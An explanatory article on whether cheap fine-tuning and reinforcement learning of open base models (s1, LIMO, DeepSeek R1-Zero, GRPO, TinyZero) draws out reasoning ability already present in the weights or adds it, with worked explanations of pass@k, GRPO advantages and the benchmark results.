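# Cheap reasoning training on open base models: was the capability latent before release, or added afterwards?

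## What is a base model, and what does making it reason mean?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length and with checks and corrections, before it answers. In early 2025, several small teams made reasoning models from language models whose weights (the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves) a company had published. They gave these models a short course of extra training, which cost tens to thousands of dollars, and scores on competition mathematics rose sharply. One explanation is that the ability was latent, meaning that the weights already held it at release and the training only brought it out. The other is that the small teams added it with their training. A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know which explanation is right, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

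### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the longest phase of its training, the model processes trillions of tokens and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a little more probability. Pretraining does not explicitly teach the model to answer questions or solve equations, but web pages and books contain many questions followed by answers, and a model cannot predict such text well without learning some of what the writers knew.

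Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log p. The unit is the bit for logarithms to base 2 and the nat, about 1.44 bits, for natural logarithms. The loss is 1 bit if the model gave the token a probability of one half, and 3 bits if it gave one eighth. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over text held back from training, and lower is better. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that this average is also a code length, because a model that predicts text well could also compress it, and the loss is the number of bits per token that the compressed version would need. The average covers cooking blogs as well as proofs, so two models with the same loss need not be equally good at mathematics.

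### Base, mid-trained and instruct models

A base model is a language model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style, as on an exam paper. An instruct model is a base model trained further on examples of requests and good replies, so that it reliably answers.

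Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a clear example of these stages because the institute published all of them, including the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then a stage of 50 to 100 billion tokens that trains the model to handle long documents. The result is Olmo 3 Base, which is then trained further in different ways. Olmo 3 Instruct gives short, direct replies, Olmo 3 Think writes a reasoning trace first, and Olmo 3 RL-Zero is trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the base stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors and the later stages about 9 days, at a total cost of roughly $2.75 million. Anyone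 who fine-tunes a downloaded model gets work on this scale for free, and the small budgets of early 2025 do not include it.

Mid-training complicates the idea of a "raw" base model. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually on more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text, mixed with general text. The task is still next-token prediction, so developers still call the product a base model. But the Olmo team included instruction data and reasoning traces in its mid-training mix to prepare the model for later training. A base model trained this way has seen a good deal of worked reasoning before anyone trains it to reason.

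Even without such a stage, a base model may have seen many examples of reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens and reports that it used only ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately synthetic text. But *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) says that the mathematics and code in that data exposed the model to a large volume of reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Most developers disclose less than this. Ettinger and colleagues complain that the leading open experiments in reinforcement learning all start from models whose pretraining and mid-training data are secret. Some base models are not released at all. Qwen 3 32B, a strong open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has no released base version, so outsiders cannot compare the model before and after its later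 training.

### Two routes to a reasoning model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning traces is the simpler route. A team collects problems with written-out solutions and trains the model to predict those solutions token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different and there is far less of it. The traces usually come from a stronger model, the teacher, in which case the procedure is also distillation. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced one of the best-known cheap models, used 1,000 traces from a Google Gemini model, and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples. Both started from an instruct model. Distillation makes the source of any improvement hard to identify, because the solutions may bring out methods the student model already had or teach it methods that only the teacher had.

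Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, without worked solutions. The model writes several attempts at each problem. The program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against a set of tests, and returns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the aim as maximising J(θ) = E[r], the expected reward r over problems and over the attempts that a model with weights θ writes for them. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which used a checking program to replace the reward model, a second neural network that earlier methods had used to score replies. Because RLVR learns only from the model's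 own attempts, the starting model must already get at least some answers right. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce.

### o1, R1 and the rush to copy them

OpenAI made reasoning models famous on 12 September 2024, when it announced o1. In the announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it credited large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's "chain of thought", another name for the reasoning trace. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12% (a table in the same announcement gives 9.3%). o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish its training method, and it hid the raw traces from users. Muennighoff and colleagues describe many attempts to reproduce the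 result, some using tree search and some using several models working together.

In January 2025 DeepSeek published a method for training a base model to reason, along with the weights. For its experimental model R1-Zero, it skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, rewarding correct results and putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. The algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning traces grew longer during training, and the model began to check its own steps and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek fixed this in the full R1 by starting with a few thousand example traces and adding further rounds of supervised fine-tuning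 and reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero was expensive to train. Its run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts by a model with 671 billion parameters. But its recipe was simple enough for smaller teams to try at a much smaller scale. They could also use R1 as a teacher, because it was a strong model with visible reasoning traces. DeepSeek itself used R1's output to distil several smaller models.

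Guo and colleagues take their results to show that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". This has some support, because even before any reinforcement learning the base model scored slightly higher on AIME than OpenAI reported for GPT-4o. But five million attempts also gave the model ample opportunity to learn something new, and the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% doesn't show whether training uncovered an existing ability or created one.

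### Counting more than one attempt

Scores like these are pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is correct. A language model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has assigned, so it may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, on 164 problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

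To estimate pass@k for a problem, the tester generates n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c correct ones. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose a model makes four attempts and one is right, so n = 4 and c = 1. For k = 2 there are six possible pairs, and three of them leave out the correct attempt. The estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 3/4 = 0.25, the plain success rate. A tempting shortcut is to take that success rate and compute 1 − (1 − 0.25)², which comes to about 0.44. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased, whereas the formula above gives the right value on average. The benchmark score is the mean of the estimates over all problems.

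A high pass@k shows that a model can sometimes solve a problem, but it doesn't make the model useful in practice, because someone still has to pick out the correct attempt. If a base model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, a single attempt will nearly always fail, but a hundred attempts will include at least one success about 87% of the time. Those successes give reinforcement learning correct answers to reward, and a developer can check for them before training by sampling enough attempts.

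### The three tests

Three benchmarks recur in the early-2025 results. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, on school topics such as algebra, geometry and number theory, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between models may be noise. MATH500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty. GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports 65% accuracy for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access, while the experts OpenAI recruited reached 69.7%.

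Pass@k is less informative when answers are easy to guess. A blind guess is right one time in a thousand on AIME, but one time in four on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options. Ten blind guesses there will include the right answer about 94% of the time, so a high pass@k on GPQA Diamond is very little evidence of reasoning.

Newer models have surpassed the scores of early 2025. OpenAI had already written in September 2024 that MATH, the larger collection from which MATH500 comes, no longer separated the best models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, from December 2025, reports that the model scored 100% on the 2025 AIME and 92.4% on GPQA Diamond. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond in tests by Artificial Analysis. The old scores are still useful for judging the models that the cheap methods started from.

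### Elicitation and teaching

Researchers call it elicitation when training brings out an ability a model already has, and teaching when training supplies one it lacked. Donoway and colleagues explain that the usual measurements do not distinguish them, because accuracy rises in both cases and can start from the same score when a latent ability and an absent one look identical in the model's default behaviour. The difference matters for safety because a latent ability may take only a little data and computing power to bring out, so people with few resources could do it. Teaching requires more information, and the barrier is easier to predict. Ye and colleagues argue that training elicits mathematical reasoning that pretraining has already put in the model, and that a few good examples are enough to activate it.

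If they are right, a developer could in principle measure the ability before releasing the weights, by sampling many attempts or by running the cheap training itself. Ordinary tests may miss it, though, so a latent ability can be absent from every score the developer publishes. Yue and colleagues report that base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical replies when the prompt contains no worked examples, yet solve hard problems given enough attempts. A test that allows one attempt and requires a particular answer format would score such a model as incapable. The problem also occurs outside mathematics. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have repeatedly found latent capabilities in models, sometimes long after release.

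If outsiders add the ability after release, tests of the released model cannot show it directly, however many attempts the tester allows. The developer would have to estimate what other people could add later, perhaps with reasoning traces from a teacher model that did not exist at release. Real training runs may well both draw out existing ability and add new ability. For the cheap reasoning models of 2025, the question is how much of the gain the developer could have found in the weights before release, and how much was added by the people who downloaded them.

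## How do s1 and LIMO work?

s1 and LIMO both start from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, and both train it by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Most of the effort went into choosing the examples, and each team then varied them to find out which features mattered. These experiments are also the teams' main evidence that the ability to reason was already in the model.

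### How the s1 team chose 1,000 problems

Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from websites. The rest included science olympiad questions, AIME problems from 1983 to 2021 and questions from admissions tests such as the LSAT. The team added 182 probability questions from Stanford's qualifying exams for PhD students in statistics, and 23 brain-teasers like those trading firms use in interviews. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model wrote a reasoning trace and a solution for every question. The team removed questions whose wording overlapped with the test benchmarks, then filtered the rest for quality, difficulty and diversity.

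The quality filter first dropped questions on which Google's service had returned an error, which left 54,116. It then dropped badly formatted questions, such as those that referred to missing images, which left 51,581.

To judge difficulty, the team tested every question on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model it was about to train. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded each attempt against the reference solution. The team removed every question that either Qwen model answered correctly, which left 24,496. The final set therefore consists mostly of problems that the 32B model had failed, although it might have solved some of them with more attempts.

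To make the set diverse, the team had Claude sort the questions by subject, using the American Mathematical Society's classification, which also covers some of the sciences. The team put 384 questions straight into the final set because it trusted their sources. These were AIME and GPQA questions that Gemini had answered correctly, and MATH questions that Gemini had answered correctly with a long trace. To fill the remaining places, the team repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, giving questions with longer traces a better chance on the assumption that harder problems need more thought. The resulting set, s1K, has 1,000 questions from 50 subjects and about 4.7 million tokens of text.

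The team had Claude grade the solutions in s1K, and it marked only 53.6% as correct. The team allowed incorrect solutions on purpose because it wanted the model to learn the reasoning process more than the answers.

### Training s1-32B

Training went through the 1,000 examples five times and updated the model's weights 315 times. The loss counted only the tokens of the traces and solutions, so the model did not learn to predict the questions. The run took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100s, GPUs that AI companies commonly use for training, which comes to about 7 GPU-hours.

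The score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems. MATH500 rose from 84.0% to 92.6%, and GPQA Diamond from 49.0% to 56.6%.

In a side experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a second version of the model with a limit of 4,096 tokens per example, which cut off the ends of 74% of the examples. This version scored only 30.0% on AIME 2024, although its traces averaged 20,721 tokens, against 6,984 for the first version. The team's explanation is that it kept reasoning because it had seen few examples in which a trace ended and an answer followed. If so, a good part of the gain on AIME depended on learning when to stop and answer, which is closer to format than to mathematics.

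### Budget forcing

The team also developed a method called budget forcing, which controls how long s1-32B reasons while it is running. In the training examples, a special marker separates the reasoning trace from the answer, and the model learns to write this marker when it has finished reasoning. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker early, and the model has to answer with what it has worked out so far. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait" to the trace, and the model continues from there.

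Muennighoff and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". The model goes through the word letter by letter, misses one r and concludes that there are two. When it is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds "Wait". The model then rereads the question, spells the word out again and gives three as its final answer.

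Budget forcing, with the marker blocked four times, raised the AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems, and the AIME 2025 score from 26.7% to 36.7%, or three more. The gains had levelled off by the sixth block, and blocking the marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops. The choice of word made little difference. When the team blocked the marker twice, "Wait" gave 53.3%, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no word each gave 50.0%, a gap of one problem.

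Length alone does not make a trace better. In another test, the team sampled repeatedly until the model produced a trace under a given length, and accuracy fell as the permitted length rose. The team suspects that the model had been on the right track from the start in the short traces, but had made mistakes and had to backtrack in the long ones.

Later work has made budget forcing look less impressive. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reviewed what models wrote after each "Wait" and found inconsistent results and a lot of repetition. Cutting the reasoning short did produce a smooth curve of accuracy against length in every model tested, including models never trained on long traces, but only because a model gets fewer problems right when it has to answer before it has finished. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026)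 points out that budget forcing also uses all the extra computing on a single line of reasoning, so the model can recover from an early misconception only by noticing and correcting it along the way.

Budget forcing changes no weights, so s1-32B was already capable of solving the two extra AIME problems. But s1-32B had already been fine-tuned, so the result is little evidence of what Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could do. The team also gave that model more computing, by sampling 64 attempts per problem and taking the most common answer, and it still could not match s1-32B. This is weaker evidence of missing ability than it may seem, because a correct answer wins such a vote only if it is more common than every wrong one. The starting model could have solved a problem several times in 64 attempts and still have given the wrong final answer.

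### Did the selection matter?

To test the filters, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same starting model on other selections from their pool. Training on a thousand random examples gave 36.7% on AIME 2024. Training on a thousand chosen only for diversity gave 26.7%, no better than the model's score before training. A thousand chosen only for long traces gave a higher score than s1K on GPQA Diamond (59.6% against 57.6%) but a lower one on AIME, although the 95% confidence interval for the AIME deficit runs from zero to 36.7 points. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME, one problem more than s1K, and took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7.

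The team concludes that all three criteria are needed. This looks plausible on AIME, though the sizes of the differences are uncertain with only 30 problems. Selection mattered much less on MATH500, where all of these models scored between 90.4% and 93.0%. Training on the random thousand raised the score by 6.6 points, compared with 9 for s1K. So for problems of moderate difficulty, almost any thousand of Gemini's traces would have produced most of the improvement.

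The result for the full set favours the view that training brings out an existing ability. If the model were learning new mathematics from the traces, it should have learned much more from 59 times as many. This result calls for caution because the confidence interval runs from 13 points worse than s1K to 20 points better, and because the full set also contains many problems that the model could already solve. DeepSeek's own distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which trained on about 800,000 examples, might have settled the question, but Muennighoff and colleagues report its AIME 2024 score as 72.6% in their main results and 58.3% in their appendix. The first figure would mean that far more data helps a great deal, and the second that it hardly helps.

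### How the LIMO team chose its problems and solutions

LIMO has two versions with different results. In February 2025, Ye and colleagues reported that training on 817 problems had raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 from 16.5% to 57.1%. The s1 team had measured 26.7% for the same starting model, using a different testing procedure. On 30 July 2025, Ye and colleagues released a revised paper with a new dataset of 800 problems and a new model, which scored 63.3% on AIME 2024.

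For the revised set, the team started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and discarded those that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics, could solve within four attempts. It gave the rest to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and kept the 2,125 problems that this model solved on one, two or three of 32 attempts.

Three reasoning models then wrote several solutions to each problem: R1, the distilled Qwen model and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The researchers read the solutions and agreed that a good one should be thorough, check its intermediate results, consider more than one possibility and go into more detail where the steps are difficult. They turned these qualities into a score that a program could compute. Length counted for 30% of it, words like "check" and "verify" for 20%, tentative words like "perhaps" and "might"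 for 25%, and connecting words like "therefore" and "since" for another 25%. The team kept the highest-scoring solution to each problem, and selected the 800 problems whose solutions scored best.

LIMO therefore measures the quality of a solution largely by its length and vocabulary, so the experiments on quality test how much the form of a solution matters.

### What the LIMO experiments found

Ye and colleagues also trained the same starting model on two much larger sets. One was 100,000 randomly chosen problems from NuminaMath with step-by-step solutions. The other was OpenThoughts, which has 114,000 problems in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles, with solutions by R1. The scores below are percentages, and the average covers ten benchmarks.

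| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 | 32.3 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 | 58.3 |
| LIMO, revised | 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 70.7 | 78.1 |

Training on NuminaMath made the model considerably worse. The team blames the lack of curation, but the NuminaMath solutions also don't have the long checks and corrections of a reasoning trace. The comparison changes the type of solution as well as the number of examples, so it can't show that fewer examples are better.

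OpenThoughts is a fairer comparison, since its solutions come from a reasoning model. LIMO still scores 13 points higher on AIME, or about four problems. Training on OpenThoughts lowered the score on GPQA, even though the dataset includes science questions. Ye and colleagues think its selection of problems was too unfocused.

The rise on GPQA from 48.0% to 70.7% is some of the best evidence for a latent ability. LIMO's examples are all mathematics, so they can't have supplied the biology and chemistry that many GPQA questions require. Most of that knowledge must have been in the model already, and training helped the model use it better.

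Next, the team tested the quality of solutions. It took 500 problems for which it had several correct solutions, sorted the solutions into five levels by its score, and trained one model on each level. Accuracy on both AIME 2024 and MATH500 fell with each step down in level. The problems were the same each time and all the solutions were correct, so the difference must lie in how the solutions were written. That difference may not be purely stylistic, because longer solutions score higher, so the models at the upper levels probably had more text to learn from. Some levels may also contain more solutions by a stronger teacher.

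The team also tested the effect of problem difficulty by training on three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions by R1. The easy set came from the two lowest levels of the MATH collection, the medium set from its three upper levels, and the hard set from AIME. The model trained on the hard set scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, and the team estimates that choosing better problems added 16 points. The same model scored 91.2% on MATH500, although the hard set contained no MATH problems.

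The 16 points appear to be the gap between the easy and hard sets. If so, the model trained on easy problems scored about 35%, more than twice the starting score. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could probably solve nearly all of those easy problems before training, so they are very unlikely to have taught it the mathematics needed for a competition exam. But R1's way of working through them may well have been new to it.

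Training on the best 400 problems was enough to reach 57.5% on AIME 2024. The score rose to 63.3% with 800 problems and 69.6% with 2,000. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first few hundred examples, as one would expect if they were bringing out an existing ability. But adding more data kept improving the model, with diminishing returns, even though the team had ranked the problems by the quality of their solutions and added the weaker ones last. The slogan "less is more", from which LIMO takes its name, therefore overstates this result.

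### The same data on two starting models

Ye and colleagues tested the effect of the starting model most directly by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and an older Alibaba model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same LIMO examples. They say that the two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, and that they differ mainly in their pretraining data, which Alibaba improved for Qwen2.5, particularly in mathematics and code.

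In the February version, the older model scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and the newer one scored 57.1%. In the revised version, those scores are 9.2% and 63.3%. The revised scores on MATH500 are 65.2% and 95.6%.

LIMO was nearly useless on one 32-billion-parameter model and very effective on another. Both models were fine-tuned on the same examples, so the difference between 10% and 57% must have been in their weights before the team began. This matters to developers because the danger or usefulness of a small public dataset depends heavily on the model it is applied to.

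The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of pretraining. Both models had already been through instruction training, which Alibaba may also have changed between generations. The experiment compares final scores, so it doesn't show how far Qwen1.5 rose from its starting point. It also involves only two models, both from one company.

Two other results support the same conclusion but don't settle it. When the LIMO team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, AIME 2024 scores ranged from 2.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 68.3% for the 72-billion-parameter one. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the LIMO examples, also scored 2.5% on AIME 2024, though it scored 58.8% on MATH500. Llama comes from a different family and had different pretraining, but this model is also only a quarter of the size of the LIMO model, so we can't tell which difference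 lowered its score.

A model that has learned more mathematics in pretraining may have more latent ability for the examples to bring out. It may also be better at learning something new from them, just as a student who knows algebra well gets more out of a lecture on number theory. In either case, we would expect Qwen2.5 to beat Qwen1.5 after the same training. The experiment therefore shows that the starting model matters a great deal, but not whether that model could already reason or was ready to learn how.

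### "Just activates it"

Both teams favour the view that the capability was latent before release. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesise that their model could already reason because the trillions of tokens used in its pretraining contained so much reasoning, and that fine-tuning "just activates" this ability.

Ye and colleagues call their version the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis, or LIMO Hypothesis. It says that sophisticated reasoning can emerge from a small number of well-designed demonstrations if pretraining has "comprehensively encoded" the relevant knowledge in the model. The demonstrations have to show the model how to use that knowledge by working through problems at length, because long solutions give it room to apply what it knows in many small steps. On this view, the number of examples needed depends on how complete the model's knowledge is and how good the examples are,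 not on the difficulty of the task.

Both teams cite *LIMA* (2023) as an inspiration. *LIMA* made a chatbot by fine-tuning LLaMa 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without any reinforcement learning. People then compared its replies to 300 test prompts with those of other systems. It outperformed OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and a version of the same LLaMa model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The LIMA researchers took this as strong support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which states that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the later training that makes it a helpful assistant, mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

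This hypothesis applies to reasoning only if the form of the reasoning affects whether the answer is correct. People comparing two chatbot replies may prefer the one with the better style, but style can't make a wrong answer on AIME right. LIMO's five levels of solution quality suggest that the form of the reasoning does affect correctness. If so, the change is no longer superficial in the original sense, because the model has gone from failing problems to solving them. Earlier studies had found that much of the difference between a base model and a chatbot lies in a narrow range of stylistic words, but *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning may be less superficial than that.

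Yang (2026), a member of the s1 team, has since made a stronger form of this claim in a doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI*. Yang argues that if 1,000 examples are enough to produce strong reasoning, the ability must already have been in the pretrained weights, and fine-tuning only teaches the model to write out its existing reasoning in a trace. Yang adds that since about half the answers in s1K are wrong, the model must be learning patterns of reasoning rather than correct answers.

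Nearly half of the solutions in s1K were wrong, which is good evidence that the model didn't improve by memorising them. But a trace can contain many sound steps and still end in a mistake, and the model could have learned from those steps. The s1 ablations don't include a version of s1K with only correct answers, so they don't show whether the wrong ones did any harm.

The argument that the capability must have been latent because there were so few training examples is less secure. The thousand examples in s1K have long traces, totaling 4.7 million tokens, roughly the length of thirty novels. Whether that is enough to teach something depends on what the model has to learn.

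A model probably learns few new facts from a small dataset. In another experiment in Yang's thesis, Yang continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them fell. Accuracy rose, from 39.5% to 56.2%, only when Yang trained it on 455 million tokens of varied text that GPT-4 had generated from the same material. If a model can barely learn the contents of a few hundred articles by training on them directly, it is unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from s1K.

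Habits may take much less training to learn than facts. Checking a result, going back after a mistake and trying a second method are the same few moves in every problem, and they appear many thousands of times in a thousand long traces. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct may have known the mathematics but rarely made these moves. In that case, the training elicited the knowledge and taught, or at least greatly strengthened, the habit of using it. The s1 and LIMO results are equally consistent with this explanation and with the claim that the model could already reason.

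Yang also writes that no amount of later training can elicit a capability that pretraining never supplied. This is true by definition, because to elicit a capability is to draw out one the model already has. Whether later training can add a capability is a separate question, and success with a thousand examples on one model isn't enough to answer it.

A developer also can't use the LIMO Hypothesis to predict, before release, whether 800 examples will transform a model. The hypothesis applies only where pretraining has encoded the relevant knowledge "comprehensively", and Ye and colleagues offer no measure of this apart from how well the model does after training. Whether the knowledge was there has to be inferred from whether the examples worked, which they did not for Qwen1.5. The developer could still find out by running the fine-tuning, since the s1 version takes less than half an hour.

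Even that would not show where the ability came from, because the teachers already had the habits that the students later showed. To separate what the student could already do from what it learned from the teachers, researchers need to measure how often the starting model solves such problems unaided, or train it without any teacher's text.

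## How cheaply can reinforcement learning make a base model reason?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses no teacher's text, so a raw base model trained this way can't be copying a stronger model's solutions. Such runs are therefore better evidence about the starting model than s1 or LIMO. The runs of 2025 cost from $9 to many thousands of dollars, but the $9 run started from a model that had already learned from a teacher. Another run, which cost under $30, started from a raw base model and trained it on simple number tasks.

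### How GRPO works

Most of the cheap runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for its mathematical models. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, often 8, 16 or 64 of them, and a program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates an advantage A for each attempt, which measures how much better it did than the group as a whole:

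A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and that of each wrong attempt is −0.38, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

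The update makes every token in an attempt with a positive advantage a little more probable, and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage a little less. All the tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, so a wrong step in a successful attempt gets as much encouragement as the step that solved the problem. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, write the quantity to maximise as the average, over all tokens in the group, of

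min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A]

minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from the one it started from. Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, there is nothing to gain from raising a good token's probability by more than 20% in one round, so a few lucky attempts can't change the model too abruptly.

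GRPO is a simplified version of PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward, and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. The critic may be as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a critic's prediction, which saves memory and compute.

### When every attempt fails

If every attempt in a group is wrong, all the rewards are 0, so their mean and every advantage are also 0. (The standard deviation is 0 too, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as Manning's textbook chapter *Training reasoning models with reinforcement learning* explains.) The model learns nothing from these attempts, despite the computing power used to write them. It also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt is right.

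If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, a group of G attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. With groups of 64, that is about 6% for a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and 47% for a success rate of 1 in 100. With groups of eight, it is about 0.8% and 8%. This probability is pass@k with k equal to the group size, so a developer can estimate before release how many problems would give reinforcement learning at least one correct answer to learn from.

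The cost of a correct attempt also depends on how often the model succeeds. According to *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026), a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct takes about 152 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s and produces roughly 460,000 attempts. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives Amazon's April 2026 price for eight A100s, an older GPU, as $21.96 an hour, or about $2.75 per GPU-hour. At that price, each attempt costs about a tenth of a cent, though H200s usually cost more. A correct attempt therefore costs about a fifth of a cent if the model succeeds half the time, and about 90 cents if it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

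Success rates also change during training. As a model improves on problems it sometimes solves, it may begin to solve others it had always failed, and those then contribute to training too. A low pass@64 before training makes progress on those problems slow at first, but not impossible.

Zeng and colleagues saw training fail when a model solved too few problems to learn from. They trained Mistral-7B, a 2023 base model from the French company Mistral, on easy, medium and hard sets of about 8,000 problems each. The harder the training set, the worse the model did. On the hard set it rarely earned a reward, and its attempts grew longer without becoming more accurate until training broke down. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, did best when trained on the hard set and worst when trained on the easy one. The number of attempts per problem also mattered. With one or four attempts, training of the larger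 Mistral-Small-24B became unstable, while 32 attempts gave an average score about 6 points higher than eight did after 100 steps.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, avoided this difficulty by filtering their data. They estimated how often a language model could solve each problem, then removed those it never solved and those that were too easy. The training set therefore contained only problems that an existing model could already solve some of the time.

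### TinyZero and the Countdown game

Pan, Zhang and colleagues released *TinyZero* in January 2025, the same month as R1. They describe it as a reproduction of R1-Zero on two tasks, multiplication and the Countdown game. Jiayi Pan, a PhD candidate, led the team at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*.

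In Countdown, the player combines a few given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. For example, the player can make 45 from 59, 66 and 80 with 59 + 66 − 80. The team's public dataset has puzzles with three or four numbers. A program can check any answer by evaluating the equation, so nobody has to write a solution.

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, on two GPUs. The team reports that the model developed "self-verification and search abilities all on its own", and that anyone can repeat the experiment for less than $30. In Countdown, searching means trying one combination after another, and verifying means working out the result and comparing it with the target. The training script includes a critic, so the team appears to have used PPO rather than GRPO.

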